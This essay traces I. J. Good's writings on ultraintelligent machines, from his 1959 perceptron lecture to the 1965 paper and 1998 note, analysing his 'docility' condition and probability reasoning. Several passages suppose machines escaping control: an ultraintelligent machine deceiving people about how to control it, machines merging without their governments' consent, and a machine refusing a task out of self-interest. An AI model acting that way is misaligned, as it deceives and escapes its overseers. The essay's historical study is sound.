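# I. J. Good's change of mind about ultraintelligent machines, from survival to extinction

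## I. J. Good and the change of mind attributed to him

Irving John Good (1916–2009), known as Jack, was a British mathematician and statistician who broke German ciphers in the Second World War and later wrote about machines more intelligent than people. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In a short autobiographical note from 1998, written in the third person, he said of that sentence that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction.'"

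Anyone can look up the 1965 paper, but the 1998 sentence became known through one book, *Our Final Invention* (2013), by the documentary filmmaker James Barrat. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from the book, prints the passage from a copy that Good's former assistant had given Barrat. Barrat thought that probably nobody else had known the note existed.

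### Good's life and work

Good was born Isidore Jacob Gudak to Jewish immigrants from Russian Poland and grew up in London, where his father mended watches, dealt in antique jewellery and wrote books. The statistician D. R. Cox (2013), in *Good, Irving John [Jack]*, an entry in the Oxford Dictionary of National Biography, gives Good's date of birth as 9 December 1916. By his own account, Good worked out at nine, in bed with diphtheria, that no fraction equals the square root of 2. He read mathematics at Jesus College, Cambridge, won the county chess championship in 1939 and finished his doctorate in 1941.

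On 27 May 1941, the day the battleship *Bismarck* sank, Good reported to Bletchley Park, the British government's codebreaking centre. He joined Hut 8, the section under the mathematician Alan Turing that attacked the German navy's Enigma ciphers, and became its main statistician. In 1943 he moved to a section under another mathematician, Max Newman, which was trying to break a German teleprinter cipher by machine. The section's first machine went wrong constantly and sometimes nearly caught fire. In *A Conversation with I. J. Good*, an interview published by the statistician David Banks (1996), Good recalled that he and a colleague, Donald Michie, used statistical work to get just enough out of it to justify building a better one. The better machine, Colossus, was an electronic computer with about 2,500 valves. In the version of his curriculum vitae posted by Virginia Tech (2004), Good credits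 himself with a part in specifying the second model and with more than half the theory for using the machines.

Good also began talking about thinking machines at Bletchley. He told Banks that he and Turing had discussed machine intelligence and automatic chess there between games of Go.

After the war Good followed Newman to Manchester University, where engineers were building one of the first computers to hold its program in its own memory. He stayed three years. In 1948 he returned to secret work at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, where he remained until 1959. He told Banks he went back partly because the Cold War was heating up and he thought he could do more good in government service. Cox records a joke Good made in the early 1950s. As a pure mathematician, Good said, he might have discovered something so important that bad people would do harm with it, whereas his work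 at GCHQ was pointless but harmless. The joke shows that the idea of a dangerous discovery was familiar to him well before he wrote about machines. In the 1998 note, Good gives the Cold War as the setting of his 1965 sentence.

From GCHQ he went to the Admiralty Research Laboratory (1959–62) and then to the Institute for Defense Analyses in the United States (1962–64), where he finished drafting the 1965 paper. He then held a research fellowship at Trinity College, Oxford, shared with the Atlas Computer Laboratory. In July 1967 he moved to Virginia Tech, in Blacksburg, as a research professor of statistics, and he retired in 1994. In 1998 he received the IEEE Computer Society's Computer Pioneer Award, which was the occasion for the 1998 note. He died on 5 April 2009 at the age of 92.

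Barrat gets several of these details wrong. He says Good was born in 1915, puts him in "Hut 18" at Bletchley, and dates to 1960 some IBM work that the curriculum vitae places in 1958/59. These errors don't affect the words he quotes from the note, but they are a reason to rely on the quotation more than on the story around it.

### Ultraintelligent machines and the intelligence explosion

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because the definition covers every intellectual activity. A machine that matches an average person at everything does not qualify either, because it must far surpass even the cleverest people.

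Good argued from this definition that an ultraintelligent machine would be better at designing machines than the people who designed it, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. If people could design this machine, it should be able to design an even better designer. The process would then repeat, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits the 1965 paper with the basic argument and notes that people now often call the event "the singularity".

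Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is stronger than his argument allows. If the first redesign adds 10 points on some scale of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never passes 20, however many generations of machine there are. If each redesign adds at least as much as the last, there is no ceiling. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how quickly designing a better machine gets harder, and the definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not settle that.

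It also does not settle what the machines would do with their ability. Good dealt with this in 1965 by saying that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make only if it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The explosion could save humanity if the machine met that condition and end humanity if it did not. So a person can go from "survival" to "extinction" while still believing that machines will outstrip people, and nothing in the 1998 passage suggests that Good had come to doubt that they would.

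### Neural networks and the perceptron

Good also thought the first such machine would probably contain a very large artificial neural network, which is a system of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, joined by connections of varying strength. Each unit adds up the signals that reach it, giving more weight to those from stronger connections, and switches on if the total is high enough. The network learns by changing the strengths of its connections.

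An early example was the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. It learned to recognise simple visual patterns. In a toy version, three light-sensitive cells feed one unit over connections with strengths 2, −1 and 1, and the unit switches on when its total exceeds 1.5. A pattern that lights the first two cells gives 2 − 1 = 1, so the unit stays off. If the trainer wanted it on, the learning rule adds 1 to the strength of each connection that was carrying a signal. The strengths become 3, 0 and 1, so the same pattern now gives 3 and the unit switches on. After enough corrections, the strengths settle at values that sort all the training patterns correctly, provided such values exist.

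IBM asked Good to assess the perceptron during a few weeks of consulting. He told Banks that the perceptron and a 1949 book by the psychologist Donald Hebb had provoked him to write the 1965 paper, and that he had thought neural networks as likely as programming to lead to an intelligent machine. Barrat suggests that the memory of Colossus also influenced Good, since a computer had helped to save the world once and might do so again, but he concedes that the link is not direct. This is a plausible guess about Good's mood, but Good's own explanation was the perceptron and Hebb.

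Hebb's book was about how groups of nerve cells that fire together come to work as a unit, and the learning rule in the 1965 paper owes more to that idea than to the perceptron. Good proposed that each artificial connection should have a fixed series of possible strengths. A connection would have a small chance of moving up one step when it contributed to switching a unit on or off, and a small chance of moving down one when it went unused for some time. He wanted these chances small because otherwise the strengths would change too quickly for the machine to be useful. He also expected people to teach the machine by reward and correction, much as they teach a child.

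That expectation matters for control because nobody writes out the behaviour of such a network line by line, so its docility would have to come largely from training.

### Belief as a number

Good's profession affects how to read his words about the future, above all the word "suspects". Cox distinguishes three meanings of probability. It can be a physical property of the world, like the rate at which a coin lands heads. It can be the strength of belief that any rational person ought to have, given certain information. Or it can be one person's own degree of belief, as long as that person's beliefs are consistent, so that someone who is 70 per cent sure of rain is 30 per cent sure of no rain. Good developed the last, subjective view while making room for the other two. He held that people could reason clearly about many important questions only in terms of probability.

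This was a minority position for most of his career. According to Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009), the dominant methods until the early 1990s were frequentist, meaning that they tie probability to how often something happens over many repetitions. A frequentist can say little about the chance that someone will build an ultraintelligent machine, because that is a single event with no repetitions to count. The subjective view allows such a probability, and Good judged it "more probable than not" that the machine would arrive within the twentieth century.

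A subjective probability is open to revision, and the rule for revising it is Bayes' theorem, after the eighteenth-century minister Thomas Bayes. The theorem is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (how probable the evidence is if the claim is true ÷ how probable it is if the claim is false)

A person who gives a claim a probability of 20 per cent puts its odds at 1 to 4. Evidence that is four times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false raises the odds to 4 to 4, or 50 per cent. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength raises them to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent.

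The codebreakers of Hut 8 used this rule daily. Because adding is easier than multiplying, Turing had them work with the logarithm of the multiplier, measured in decibans. Good later called this logarithm the weight of evidence. Ten decibans multiply the odds by 10, and one deciban multiplies them by about 1.26, enough to move a belief from 50 to roughly 56 per cent. The IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* describes the deciban as the smallest weight of evidence that intuition can detect. When Good arrived, his colleagues were writing their scores in decibans to one decimal place. He proposed counting in half-decibans, which shortened most scores to a single digit, and he believed this must have halved the time the work took. He told Banks that he once asked Turing whether the method was really Bayes' theorem, and that Turing replied, "I suppose so."

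No evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero, since zero times anything is zero. Barrat heard from Golde Holtzman, a fellow statistician and friend of Good's, that Good late in life raised his probability for the existence of God from zero to 0.1. Evidence can't have caused that change, so he must have decided that zero was the wrong place to start. Barrat gives roughly this explanation, saying that Good wanted to be able to learn from new data if any arose.

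Good already gave extinction some weight in an earlier report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), which named both "Utopia" and "the extermination of the human race" as possible results of an explosion in machine design. For someone who gives weight to both outcomes, a fairly modest change in the probabilities can change which word best sums up their view. To take invented figures, someone who put the chance of extinction at 30 per cent in 1965 and 60 per cent in 1998 would have good reason to replace "survival" with "extinction". Moving from one figure to the other takes between five and six decibans of evidence, which multiplies the odds by three and a half. Good would have thought that respectable evidence but nothing like proof.

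He gave no figure in the passage that Barrat prints, so the probabilities he had in mind are unknown. But he spent his life grading beliefs, and "suspects" commits him to much less than "knows" or "is sure" would have. The 1965 sentence has no such hedge and uses the categorical "depends on". Comparing only these two sentences makes him seem to have gone from confidence in one outcome to suspicion of its opposite.

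Good's other writings may not support this account. If he was hopeful in the 1960s and had become afraid by 1998, his early work should mention the danger little or not at all, and his later work should mention it more. If he held both hope and fear from 1959 onwards and only the balance between them shifted, the danger should appear in his work from the start, along with his ideas for dealing with it.

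## 1959 to 1962: a first forecast that allowed for extermination

Good first wrote that machines might wipe out humanity at the end of a paper about the perceptron. The paper began as a lecture he gave on 17 December 1958 at IBM's research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York. IBM issued the text on 2 June 1959 as Research Lecture RC-115. He may have revised it in between, so his audience may not have heard the sentence about extermination. The text is 17 pages long, nearly all about brains and artificial nerve cells, and the forecast takes up most of the last page.

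### The lecture on the perceptron

Good began with two ways of building an intelligent machine. Engineers could imitate the physiology of the brain, or they could analyse intelligent behaviour and write programs to reproduce it, like the early chess and theorem-proving programs. He noted that imitating the brain might succeed even if nobody understood intelligence, because people can copy a structure without understanding it.

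The perceptron was an attempt of this kind. Good explained its purpose by imagining a newborn baby who sees a large number of squares and circles, and asking whether the baby would form the two concepts unaided or only if someone rewarded the right answers. An ordinary computer could tell the shapes apart if a programmer defined both exactly, but Rosenblatt wanted a machine that would learn to do so without a definition.

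Good was unimpressed by the evidence. He had heard that Rosenblatt had told a recent symposium that his new mathematical work replaced the old and was also incorrect. Good could find no proper report of the experiments. The machine seemed able to tell whether a shape was in the left or right half of its field, and was rumoured to be able to separate squares from circles. He credited Rosenblatt first with a good name, which had brought publicity and a grant of $100,000. But he thought the idea reasonable and wanted mathematicians to work on it.

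He thought it might work because of an analogy with a method of indexing documents on punched cards. Suppose a card has 100 positions, and each index term is a pattern of holes at 13 of them, chosen at random. The card for a document with five terms has all five patterns, which together fill about half the positions. The patterns overlap, but if there are enough positions, a search for one term seldom turns up a wrong card. Good suggested that the brain might likewise use each nerve cell in a great many concepts. If a machine worked this way, nobody could open it and find a single part that held a given concept.

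In the lecture, Good also defined learning in a way that bears on the forecast. He wrote that an organisation with an aim learns if it uses experience to change its procedure in a way that tends to improve it. It learns at a second level if it also improves its method of changing the procedure, and so on. The aim stays the same at every level.

### Utopia or extermination

Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" to develop. Counting from the lecture, that means between 1972 and 1988, with 1978 in the middle. The guess assumed that people would build such a brain within the next 100 years, which he thought more likely than not. He argued for an early date on the grounds that electronic parts might be a million times as fast as nerve cells within ten years, and that people could select designs intelligently, whereas evolution is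 blind and wasteful.

He then supposed that someone had built a machine that was "good enough", at a cost of perhaps $100 million. Its owners could set it to design a better machine, after which an "explosion" would "clearly" occur. This was a lower requirement than his 1965 definition of an ultraintelligent machine, since a machine could be good enough to design machines while being poor at everything else. But in the same sentence he imagined people handing over "all the problems of science and technology" to machines, which would take much broader ability. He did not explain how the machines would gain it.

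Good added that once machines did all the science and technology, people would no longer need to work. He thought the result could be a utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on "how the problem is handled by the machines".

It isn't clear what "the problem" is. The preceding sentence is about people who no longer need to work, so Good may have meant what to do with them, but he may also have meant the new situation as a whole. Either way, the machines decide. He did not mention governments, owners or voters at this point, and he did not suggest that the machines would have to seize anything, because people would already have handed over the work.

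His remedy was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings", which he called the important thing. This fits his definition of learning, in which a machine improves its procedures but keeps its aim. A machine that starts out serving people should then go on doing so however capable it becomes.

The lecture gives two reasons to doubt that it would be so simple. First, Good did not say how anyone would put such an aim into a machine. The perceptron's trainer could only reinforce particular responses, and a machine that has learned to give the responses its trainer likes may not have the aim the trainer had in mind. Second, Good suggested that an automaton might reward itself whenever it found a better way of classifying its experience, much as a child takes pleasure in understanding things. Such a machine would have a motive of its own, which might conflict with serving people.

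Jack Williamson had already described a further difficulty in his 1947 story *With Folded Hands*. Its machines exist "to serve and obey and guard men from harm", but they interfere with every part of human life and lobotomise people who resist, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early ideas about the dangers of artificial intelligence. This aim is very close to the one Good proposed, so he would at least have had to say what he meant by service.

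In his closing paragraph, Good also proposed more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers. He thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size", so there would be only a very short time between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He wanted the simulation work to lengthen this period and give people a chance to adapt.

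Whether the extra work would gain people time depends on how it changes the date of the explosion. Suppose, with invented dates, that moderately clever programs arrive in 1965 and the explosion comes in 1978. People then have 13 years to get used to clever machines. If the same research brings the explosion forward to 1968, they have three. Good did not consider this possibility. Even so, he was already asking how people could gain time, which suggests he did not expect only benefits from the machines. Muehlhauser's timeline quotes the utopia passage but omits Good's paragraph about gaining time.

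### Turing's remark about control

Turing (1951) had made a related prediction on the radio some eight years earlier in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme that the BBC produced in Manchester. He thought that once machines had begun to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect the machines "to take control". He referred listeners to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. In another BBC talk that year, he considered keeping thinking machines subservient by turning off their power at strategic moments, and said that people would feel greatly humbled even if this worked.

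Turing predicted a machine takeover but did not say in that remark what would happen to people afterwards, while Good named extermination as a possibility but did not describe a takeover. Turing expected the machines to sharpen their wits by talking to one another, uninterrupted by death, whereas Good expected each machine to design a better one. Muehlhauser sets the two predictions side by side and describes Good's explosion as a route to "dangerous machine takeover", which reads Turing's idea into Good's passage.

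Good had left Manchester by the time of Turing's talk, and nothing in his writings of these years shows that he heard it or knew what Turing had said in it. He may still have got the idea of danger from Turing, since the two had discussed machine intelligence during the war and Max Newman, Good's old superior, was a regular on the programme's panel.

Good's published references to Turing concern whether machines can think. Good (1951), in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*, discussed a book on computers by the mathematical physicist Douglas Hartree and remarked that Turing and others had given some attention to how to program a machine to think for itself. He added that a machine would probably go from inferior to superior to a man once it could do its own programming, and that such a machine might become "a modern oracle", but he mentioned no danger.

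In an article of January 1959, Good discussed Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think and called it unconstructive. Although the two had been friends, Good said he did not know whether Turing had ever tried to work out how to organise the program. He did not name Turing in the IBM lecture.

Good could also have drawn on the mathematician John von Neumann, on Karel Čapek, or on his own 1951 review, which is the earliest source he gave for the explosion when he returned to it in 1962. In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, von Neumann spoke of a "critical size" above which machines that build machines could produce ever more complex ones, in a process that could become "explosive". Good uses both "critical size" and "explosion" on his last page. The IBM lecture cites von Neumann, but apparently for his work on getting reliable results from unreliable parts. In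 Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, robots kill all but one human. Turing's influence on Good's interest in thinking machines is well supported, but his influence on the passage about extermination is a guess.

### The 1962 chapter

Good (1962) returned to the subject in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared in *The Scientist Speculates*, a collection he edited with two colleagues. He began with Turing's 1950 paper and then discussed how a machine might reach human ability. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but our ancestors had human form for only about a million of them, so Good concluded that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. From there, he thought, people could get to the equivalent of a baby at many times the expense, and to "the baby Newton and better" for a small percentage more. They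 could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

Good predicted that an "explosive development in science" would "unquestionably" follow, meaning scientific progress far faster than any before it. He expected medicine to advance greatly from one month to the next, and he thought human scientists might end up in a supporting role.

The machines could also give political and economic advice. They would need to, because they would cause overpopulation by eliminating disease, and the low-grade robots they designed would cause unemployment. Good thought people would take the advice if it was sensible and came from boxes impressive enough to confer status.

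All this assumed that the machines were "properly 'motivated'". Some readers might object that a machine cannot have motives because it feels neither pleasure nor pain. Good replied that a homing missile behaves as if it had a motive, and that machines might turn out to have feelings. His first reply is enough, since a missile does its damage whether or not it feels anything. The same is true of a machine with the wrong aim, but Good didn't pursue that.

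Good worried that the machines might come into conflict with one another, so he wanted there eventually to be only one of these "futuristic oracles", under the control of the United Nations. If America and Russia built the first two, he expected the machines to hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to merge into one. He called this a possible route to world government and added, "Oracles of the world unite!"

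In this scene the machines make the decision, which goes unmentioned in the joke. Two governments would each have built a machine at enormous expense, and the machines would merge without asking either government. Good expected the result to be world peace. D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) starts from a similar rivalry between the superpowers, but in it one of the computers takes control of the planet.

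Good treated the robots similarly. They would take their orders from people, he wrote, but their "brains" would probably be inside the main machines, which would be in continuous contact with their bodies. If so, a main machine that stopped cooperating could use the robots as its workforce. Good mentioned this arrangement only to explain how the robots would work.

A note to the chapter comes closer to a warning. Good wrote that people would tend to say a machine had made a judgement when it reached a decision by a logic its designers and programmers did not fully understand. He expected machines that learned by reinforcement to make such judgements. Governments might be taking advice from these same machines, but he treated the point as a matter of definition and did not pursue it.

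Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978, the middle of the range he had given in the IBM lecture. He also thought machine intelligence more likely than not had no ceiling. If there was one, he looked to specially bred men and women of genius for the explosive progress instead, and thought they might then find a way past the ceiling.

The IEEE Computer Society quotes a hardware forecast by Good, which it dates to 1962 without saying where he made it. The forecast is not in this chapter. Good predicted that by 1978 components would reach 10 billion pulses per second, and that a machine with a million units might be large enough to model the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, especially if it had another 100 billion binary digits of slower storage. The society equates that storage with about a gigabyte, but 100 billion binary digits is 12.5 gigabytes.

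Good's figures elsewhere make the million units look reasonable. In the 1962 chapter he gave the cortex some 10 billion nerve cells, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites, the branches that receive signals. Each unit would therefore have to stand in for 10,000 cells. According to the IBM lecture, a cell must rest for about a thousandth of a second after firing, so 10,000 cells could fire at most 10 million times a second. A unit running at 10 billion pulses per second would have a thousand pulses for each firing, or ten for each dendrite. This calculation shows only that the machine might be fast enough. It doesn't cover how to connect the units or what to teach them, so it gives no indication of what goals the machine would have.

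### Good's optimism before 1965

The dangers Good named in the 1962 chapter were overpopulation, unemployment and war between machines. He expected the machines to help solve the first two and thought a merger could prevent the third. He did not mention extermination or the possibility that the machines would take control against people's wishes. The only trace of his 1959 remedy is the phrase "properly 'motivated'".

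He had not disowned the earlier passage. He cited the IBM lecture twice in the chapter's notes, once as a source for the word "explosive", and a reader who looked up that note would have found the page about extermination. He may have thought the possibility too grim for a book of entertaining speculations, or come to think it less likely. He gave no reason or probability in either text.

IBM issued Good's sentence about extermination in 1959, 39 years before the 1998 note, so he was not simply an optimist who discovered the danger late in life. When he introduced the "intelligence explosion" in 1965, he referred readers to the 1951 review, the IBM lecture and the 1962 chapter, which between them discuss an oracle, extermination and world government.

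One sentence in a 17-page lecture is also too little evidence that Good was predicting doom, especially as he went on to write a cheerful chapter on the same subject. The sentence does show that he thought survival depended on the machines' aims, and that people would have the chance to set those aims. Someone who held that view could grow more pessimistic by losing confidence that people would choose the aims well, or that they would get to choose them at all.

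## 1963 to 1965: why Good wanted an ultraintelligent machine built soon

According to Good's own footnote, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* came out of two talks, one in October 1962 at a conference on biological communication in Los Angeles and the other in January 1963 at the winter meetings of the IEEE, an American engineering society. He finished a first draft in April 1963 and a slightly amended version in May 1964. The dblp computer science index lists the paper on pages 31 to 88 of *Advances in Computers*, Volume 6 (1965), though some bibliographies date it to 1966. The text is therefore a year or two older than its usual publication date.

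Most of the paper's 58 pages are about how the brain might store words and memories. Good's views on what the machine would mean for people take up little more than a page near the start, plus the opening sentence and a few lines in the conclusions.

### The opening sentence

Good opened with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, but the little support he gave for it comes a few pages later, in a section on the machine's value. He wrote there that the machine would give the human race "a good chance of surviving indefinitely". He also thought that machines might be able to solve social problems, both those that machines caused and those due to "microbes and men". "Microbes" must mean disease, and "men" could cover anything from poverty to war. He never mentioned nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union or the Cold War in the paper.

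Barrat's explanation is that Good felt humanity was beset by the nuclear arms race, pollution, war and other problems, and that only better thinking could save it. He gives no source for this, and elsewhere he is more careful. He calls the connection between the paper and Good's war work a "link in my mind". He bases that link partly on a conversation with Golde Holtzman, who told him that the Second World War, the Holocaust and Turing's fate had stirred Good's feelings. He says only that Good "might have been thinking" about the Soviet Union, the Cuban missile crisis, the assassination of President Kennedy and the fighting in Southeast Asia.

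The dates fit some of Barrat's suggestions better than others. Good gave his Los Angeles talk in the month of the missile crisis, but Kennedy died seven months after Good finished his first draft. The arms race is the most likely of the suggestions, because Good placed the sentence in the Cold War in his 1998 note. But he was describing when he wrote it, and may not have meant the Cold War as his reason.

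Good may also have been thinking about funding. He explained in the introduction that he would discuss the machine's value because its cost would be very large. Claiming that everyone's survival depended on the machine could have helped him ask for the money.

### From the definition to the docility condition

Good's argument from the definition takes him three sentences. In brief, it has five steps:

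1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. The machine could therefore design better machines.
4. An intelligence explosion would follow.
5. The first such machine is therefore the last invention people need make, provided that it meets the docility condition.

Good's condition that the machine be docile applies only to his claim that it would be the last invention people need to make. The intelligence explosion would happen whether or not the machine is docile. If it isn't, people still have to invent a way to control something much cleverer than they are.

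As Barrat points out, Good thought people would have to learn from the machine itself how to control it. This looks circular, because the machine must already be docile before anyone knows how to keep it so. But Good required only that it be docile "enough." Ordinary training might produce a machine that would answer one question honestly, and its answer could then help people make it safe in every other respect.

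Good's condition has two weaknesses. People could not easily check the machine's explanation of how to control it, since it would far surpass them at everything, including deception. A machine trying to escape control could describe a method that didn't work. The condition also covers only the first machine, but the later ones would be the ones to leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later machines, and asked who he was to guess what principles they would use. Control over the first machine would have to extend to successors whose design he could not predict.

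Good considered a disobedient machine only as an obstacle to the intelligence explosion. He mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He thought this difficulty could be overcome, even if machines can be egotistical, because the machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment. This explains how progress could continue but leaves the problem of control unsolved, since a machine that refuses a request out of self-interest and then improves itself beyond recognition is exactly what the docility condition is meant to exclude.

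When Good restated the argument in his conclusions, he left out the condition that the machine be docile. There he says the machine is the last invention people need make, because it will lead to an intelligence explosion. Other writers have also left the condition out. In a passage on machine learning, *Time Is*, a declassified American paper, credits Good with saying that learning without limit would be the last invention "man will ever have to make". The passage doesn't mention docility. Barrat complains that people who quote Good almost always drop both the condition and the opening sentence. Without them, a reader can't see why Good wanted the machine or what he thought could go wrong.

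### What the machine would cost and what it would be worth

In August 1962 the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good heard a similar remark at the IEEE meetings. He took it as proof that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion.

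He granted that a machine with only ordinary abilities would be a waste of money. But he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could get ultraintelligence for double the cost. Bowden's comparison left out this possibility. A human brain is a cheap substitute for a machine of human ability, but human reproduction cannot produce an ultraintelligent person.

Good gave no reason for choosing double. Good (1962) had put the step from a baby to "the baby Newton and better" at a small percentage of the cost, though a Newton would still fall short of his 1965 definition. Elsewhere in the 1965 paper, he suggested that spending more money could make up for less ingenuity. A well-designed machine with a billion components might be capable of learning its way to ultraintelligence, and a much more carelessly designed one with ten thousand billion might be equally good. Poor design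 could therefore multiply the number of components by 10,000, so a factor of two is minor by comparison. This range also suggests that he could not have known the cost of either machine closely.

Good estimated the machine's value by comparing it with that of John Maynard Keynes, whose value to the world the economist C. F. Carter had put at no less than £100,000 million. Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine must be worth far more. Since it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, he thought it might not be extravagant to value it at a "megakeynes", a million times Carter's figure, or £100,000 million million.

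Good thought that simulating all of a person's nerve cells might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars each. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a "millikeynes", which is £100 million, or about $280 million at the exchange rate of the time. Even that would be hard to raise without building the machine first. If the project costs a millikeynes and returns a megakeynes, it breaks even at one chance of success in a billion.

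But in this calculation the only loss from failure is the money spent. In the sentence that mentions the megakeynes, Good had also written that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine's value might be negative. Suppose that a good outcome is worth one megakeynes and a bad one is worth minus one. If the two are equally likely, the expected value of a working machine is zero. If the chance of a good outcome is 49 per cent, the expected loss is a fiftieth of a megakeynes, or 20,000 times Carter's figure for Keynes. The price of building the machine hardly matters by comparison, and the project's value depends almost entirely on whether a working machine would be good for people. Good's joke units are accurate enough to show this, but he went on to discuss how much money people might raise.

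### The subassembly theory

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large neural network because of a theory about the brain, which takes up the longest part of the paper. The theory starts from Hebb's cell assemblies, which are groups of nerve cells that fire together. Each assembly usually corresponds to a word or a single thought. Good thought an assembly stayed active for about half a second and suppressed activity in the rest of the cortex while it did, so that only one assembly dominated at a time.

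Good added that when an assembly tires and breaks up, smaller groups of its cells, which he called subassemblies, go on firing, typically for about ten seconds. Different assemblies share subassemblies, so those still firing from recent thoughts help to set off the next thought.

He illustrated this with people who can recite π to several hundred places, such as the mathematician A. C. Aitken. The current digit alone does not determine the next, because the same digit is followed by different digits in different places. But if no run of six digits occurs twice in the stretch someone has memorised, the last six always determine the next one. For example, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6 is followed by 5. In Good's account, each digit has several subassemblies that die out at different rates. The combination still firing therefore depends on which digits came up recently and in what order, and it sets off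 the assembly for the next digit.

Good then considered how a machine might do the same with language. A vocabulary of 30,000 words has about 450 million pairs, each with its own strength of association, not counting groups of three or more words. An ordinary computer would have to keep long lists and compare them, while a network could hold the associations in the strengths of its connections and respond as a whole.

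Good's figures for speed also implied that the machine would need many components working in parallel. He expected large computers to reach a billion pulses per second by 1980 and to be perhaps a million times as fast as the brain. But he gave the cortex about five billion nerve cells, all able to work at once, each with thousands of connections. Even at a thousand connections per cell, that makes five thousand billion connections, so a machine with components a million times as fast would still need about five million of them working in parallel. Good's own guess was "millions of units". He allowed that a machine with reliable parts might manage without this parallelism, since nerve cells are unreliable and the brain may waste much of its capacity compensating.

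Another attraction of the network was that it might learn meanings through reward and correction. Programming a machine to handle meaning might instead require somebody to devise a language in which every statement had one standard form, which Good thought extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, or perhaps a job for an ultraintelligent machine. He wanted the machine to be good at ordinary language so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. Its lessons would presumably include how to control it. Whether people could trust those lessons would depend on what the machine had learned from its instructor, and Good discussed only how it would learn words and concepts, not how it would learn to be docile.

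In this context Good wrote, "But probably Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image." A deus ex machina was a god whom ancient theatres lowered onto the stage by crane, often to rescue the characters from a hopeless situation, and Good joined it to the biblical story of God making man in his own image. Read with the sentence before it, about the unknowable principles of later machines, this is a prediction that engineers would copy the brain the first time because it was the only working example. The joke also fits his opening sentence, where he was asking for a machine that would save everyone. Nothing around the quotation in 1965 suggests that the god would inherit human faults, although a reader could easily take it that way in the 1998 note, where Good quoted it again.

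### When Good expected it

In the IBM lecture and the 1962 chapter, Good's central guess for the ultraintelligent machine was 1978. In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that people would build it within the twentieth century. He also expected that by about 1980 people working very closely with computers would achieve things impressive enough to attract large grants for further development, so he seems to have placed the machine after 1980. "Early construction" therefore meant roughly 20 to 35 years from the time of writing, and he did not expect anyone to start designing the machine until "many people have talked big, and others have built small".

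Good thought it more probable than not that people would build the machine in the twentieth century and that it would be the last invention they need make. To be consistent, he had to think each claim at least as likely as the two together. He had already written that the machine would be the last necessary invention only if it was docile enough. If he gave a 70 per cent chance to people building it by 2000, he would have had to give a chance of more than 71 per cent to its being docile enough once built, because 70 per cent of 71 per cent is just under a half.

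Read literally, the sentence implies that Good was optimistic about controlling the machine. He may have been abbreviating, and a summary that omits a condition is weak evidence for a precise belief. But Good wrote about probability professionally, and the sentence is the closest thing in the paper to an estimate of how likely the machine was to be controllable.

### Hopes and fears

The paper's hopeful and fearful remarks are easiest to compare side by side.

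| Part of the paper | Hopeful | Fearful |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Survival depends on building the machine early. People will probably build the "deus ex machina" in their own image. | None |
| The machine's value | It is the last invention people need make. It gives humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely and may be worth a megakeynes. Machines might solve the social problems they create, and others besides. People will respect them and perhaps love them. | It must be docile enough to explain how to control it. The sign of its value is uncertain. Humanity may become redundant. Machines will create social problems, and people will fear them. Machines may be egotistical. |
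| The theory of meaning | The "reward" from further research will be great. | Or the "punishment" will be. |
| Conclusions | It is more likely than not that people will build the machine this century and that it will be the last invention they need make. | None |

Good also wrote that the machines would transform society in an unimaginable way, which could be good or bad. The line about reward or punishment is a joke about training by reinforcement. It concerns experiments on his theory of the brain, so it is weak evidence of his views on the machines.

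Good's fears appear only in the middle of the paper, so a hurried reader who looked at just the opening and conclusions would find only his hopes. Virginia Tech's catalogue entry for a 2005 reprint of the paper's opening pages also leaves out the fears, because its abstract consists of Good's first two paragraphs. Those paragraphs include the sentence about survival but not the condition that the machine be docile.

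In the middle section, Good wrote that the machines "will create" social problems but only that they "might also be able to" solve them. He described the worst outcome more vaguely, as "the opposite possibility, that the human race will become redundant". In British usage, redundant workers are people who have lost their jobs, so this could mean the unemployment of the 1962 chapter on a larger scale. But Good presented it as the opposite of surviving indefinitely, so he may have meant that humanity would come to an end. Either way, "redundant" is milder than "extermination", the word he had used in 1959.

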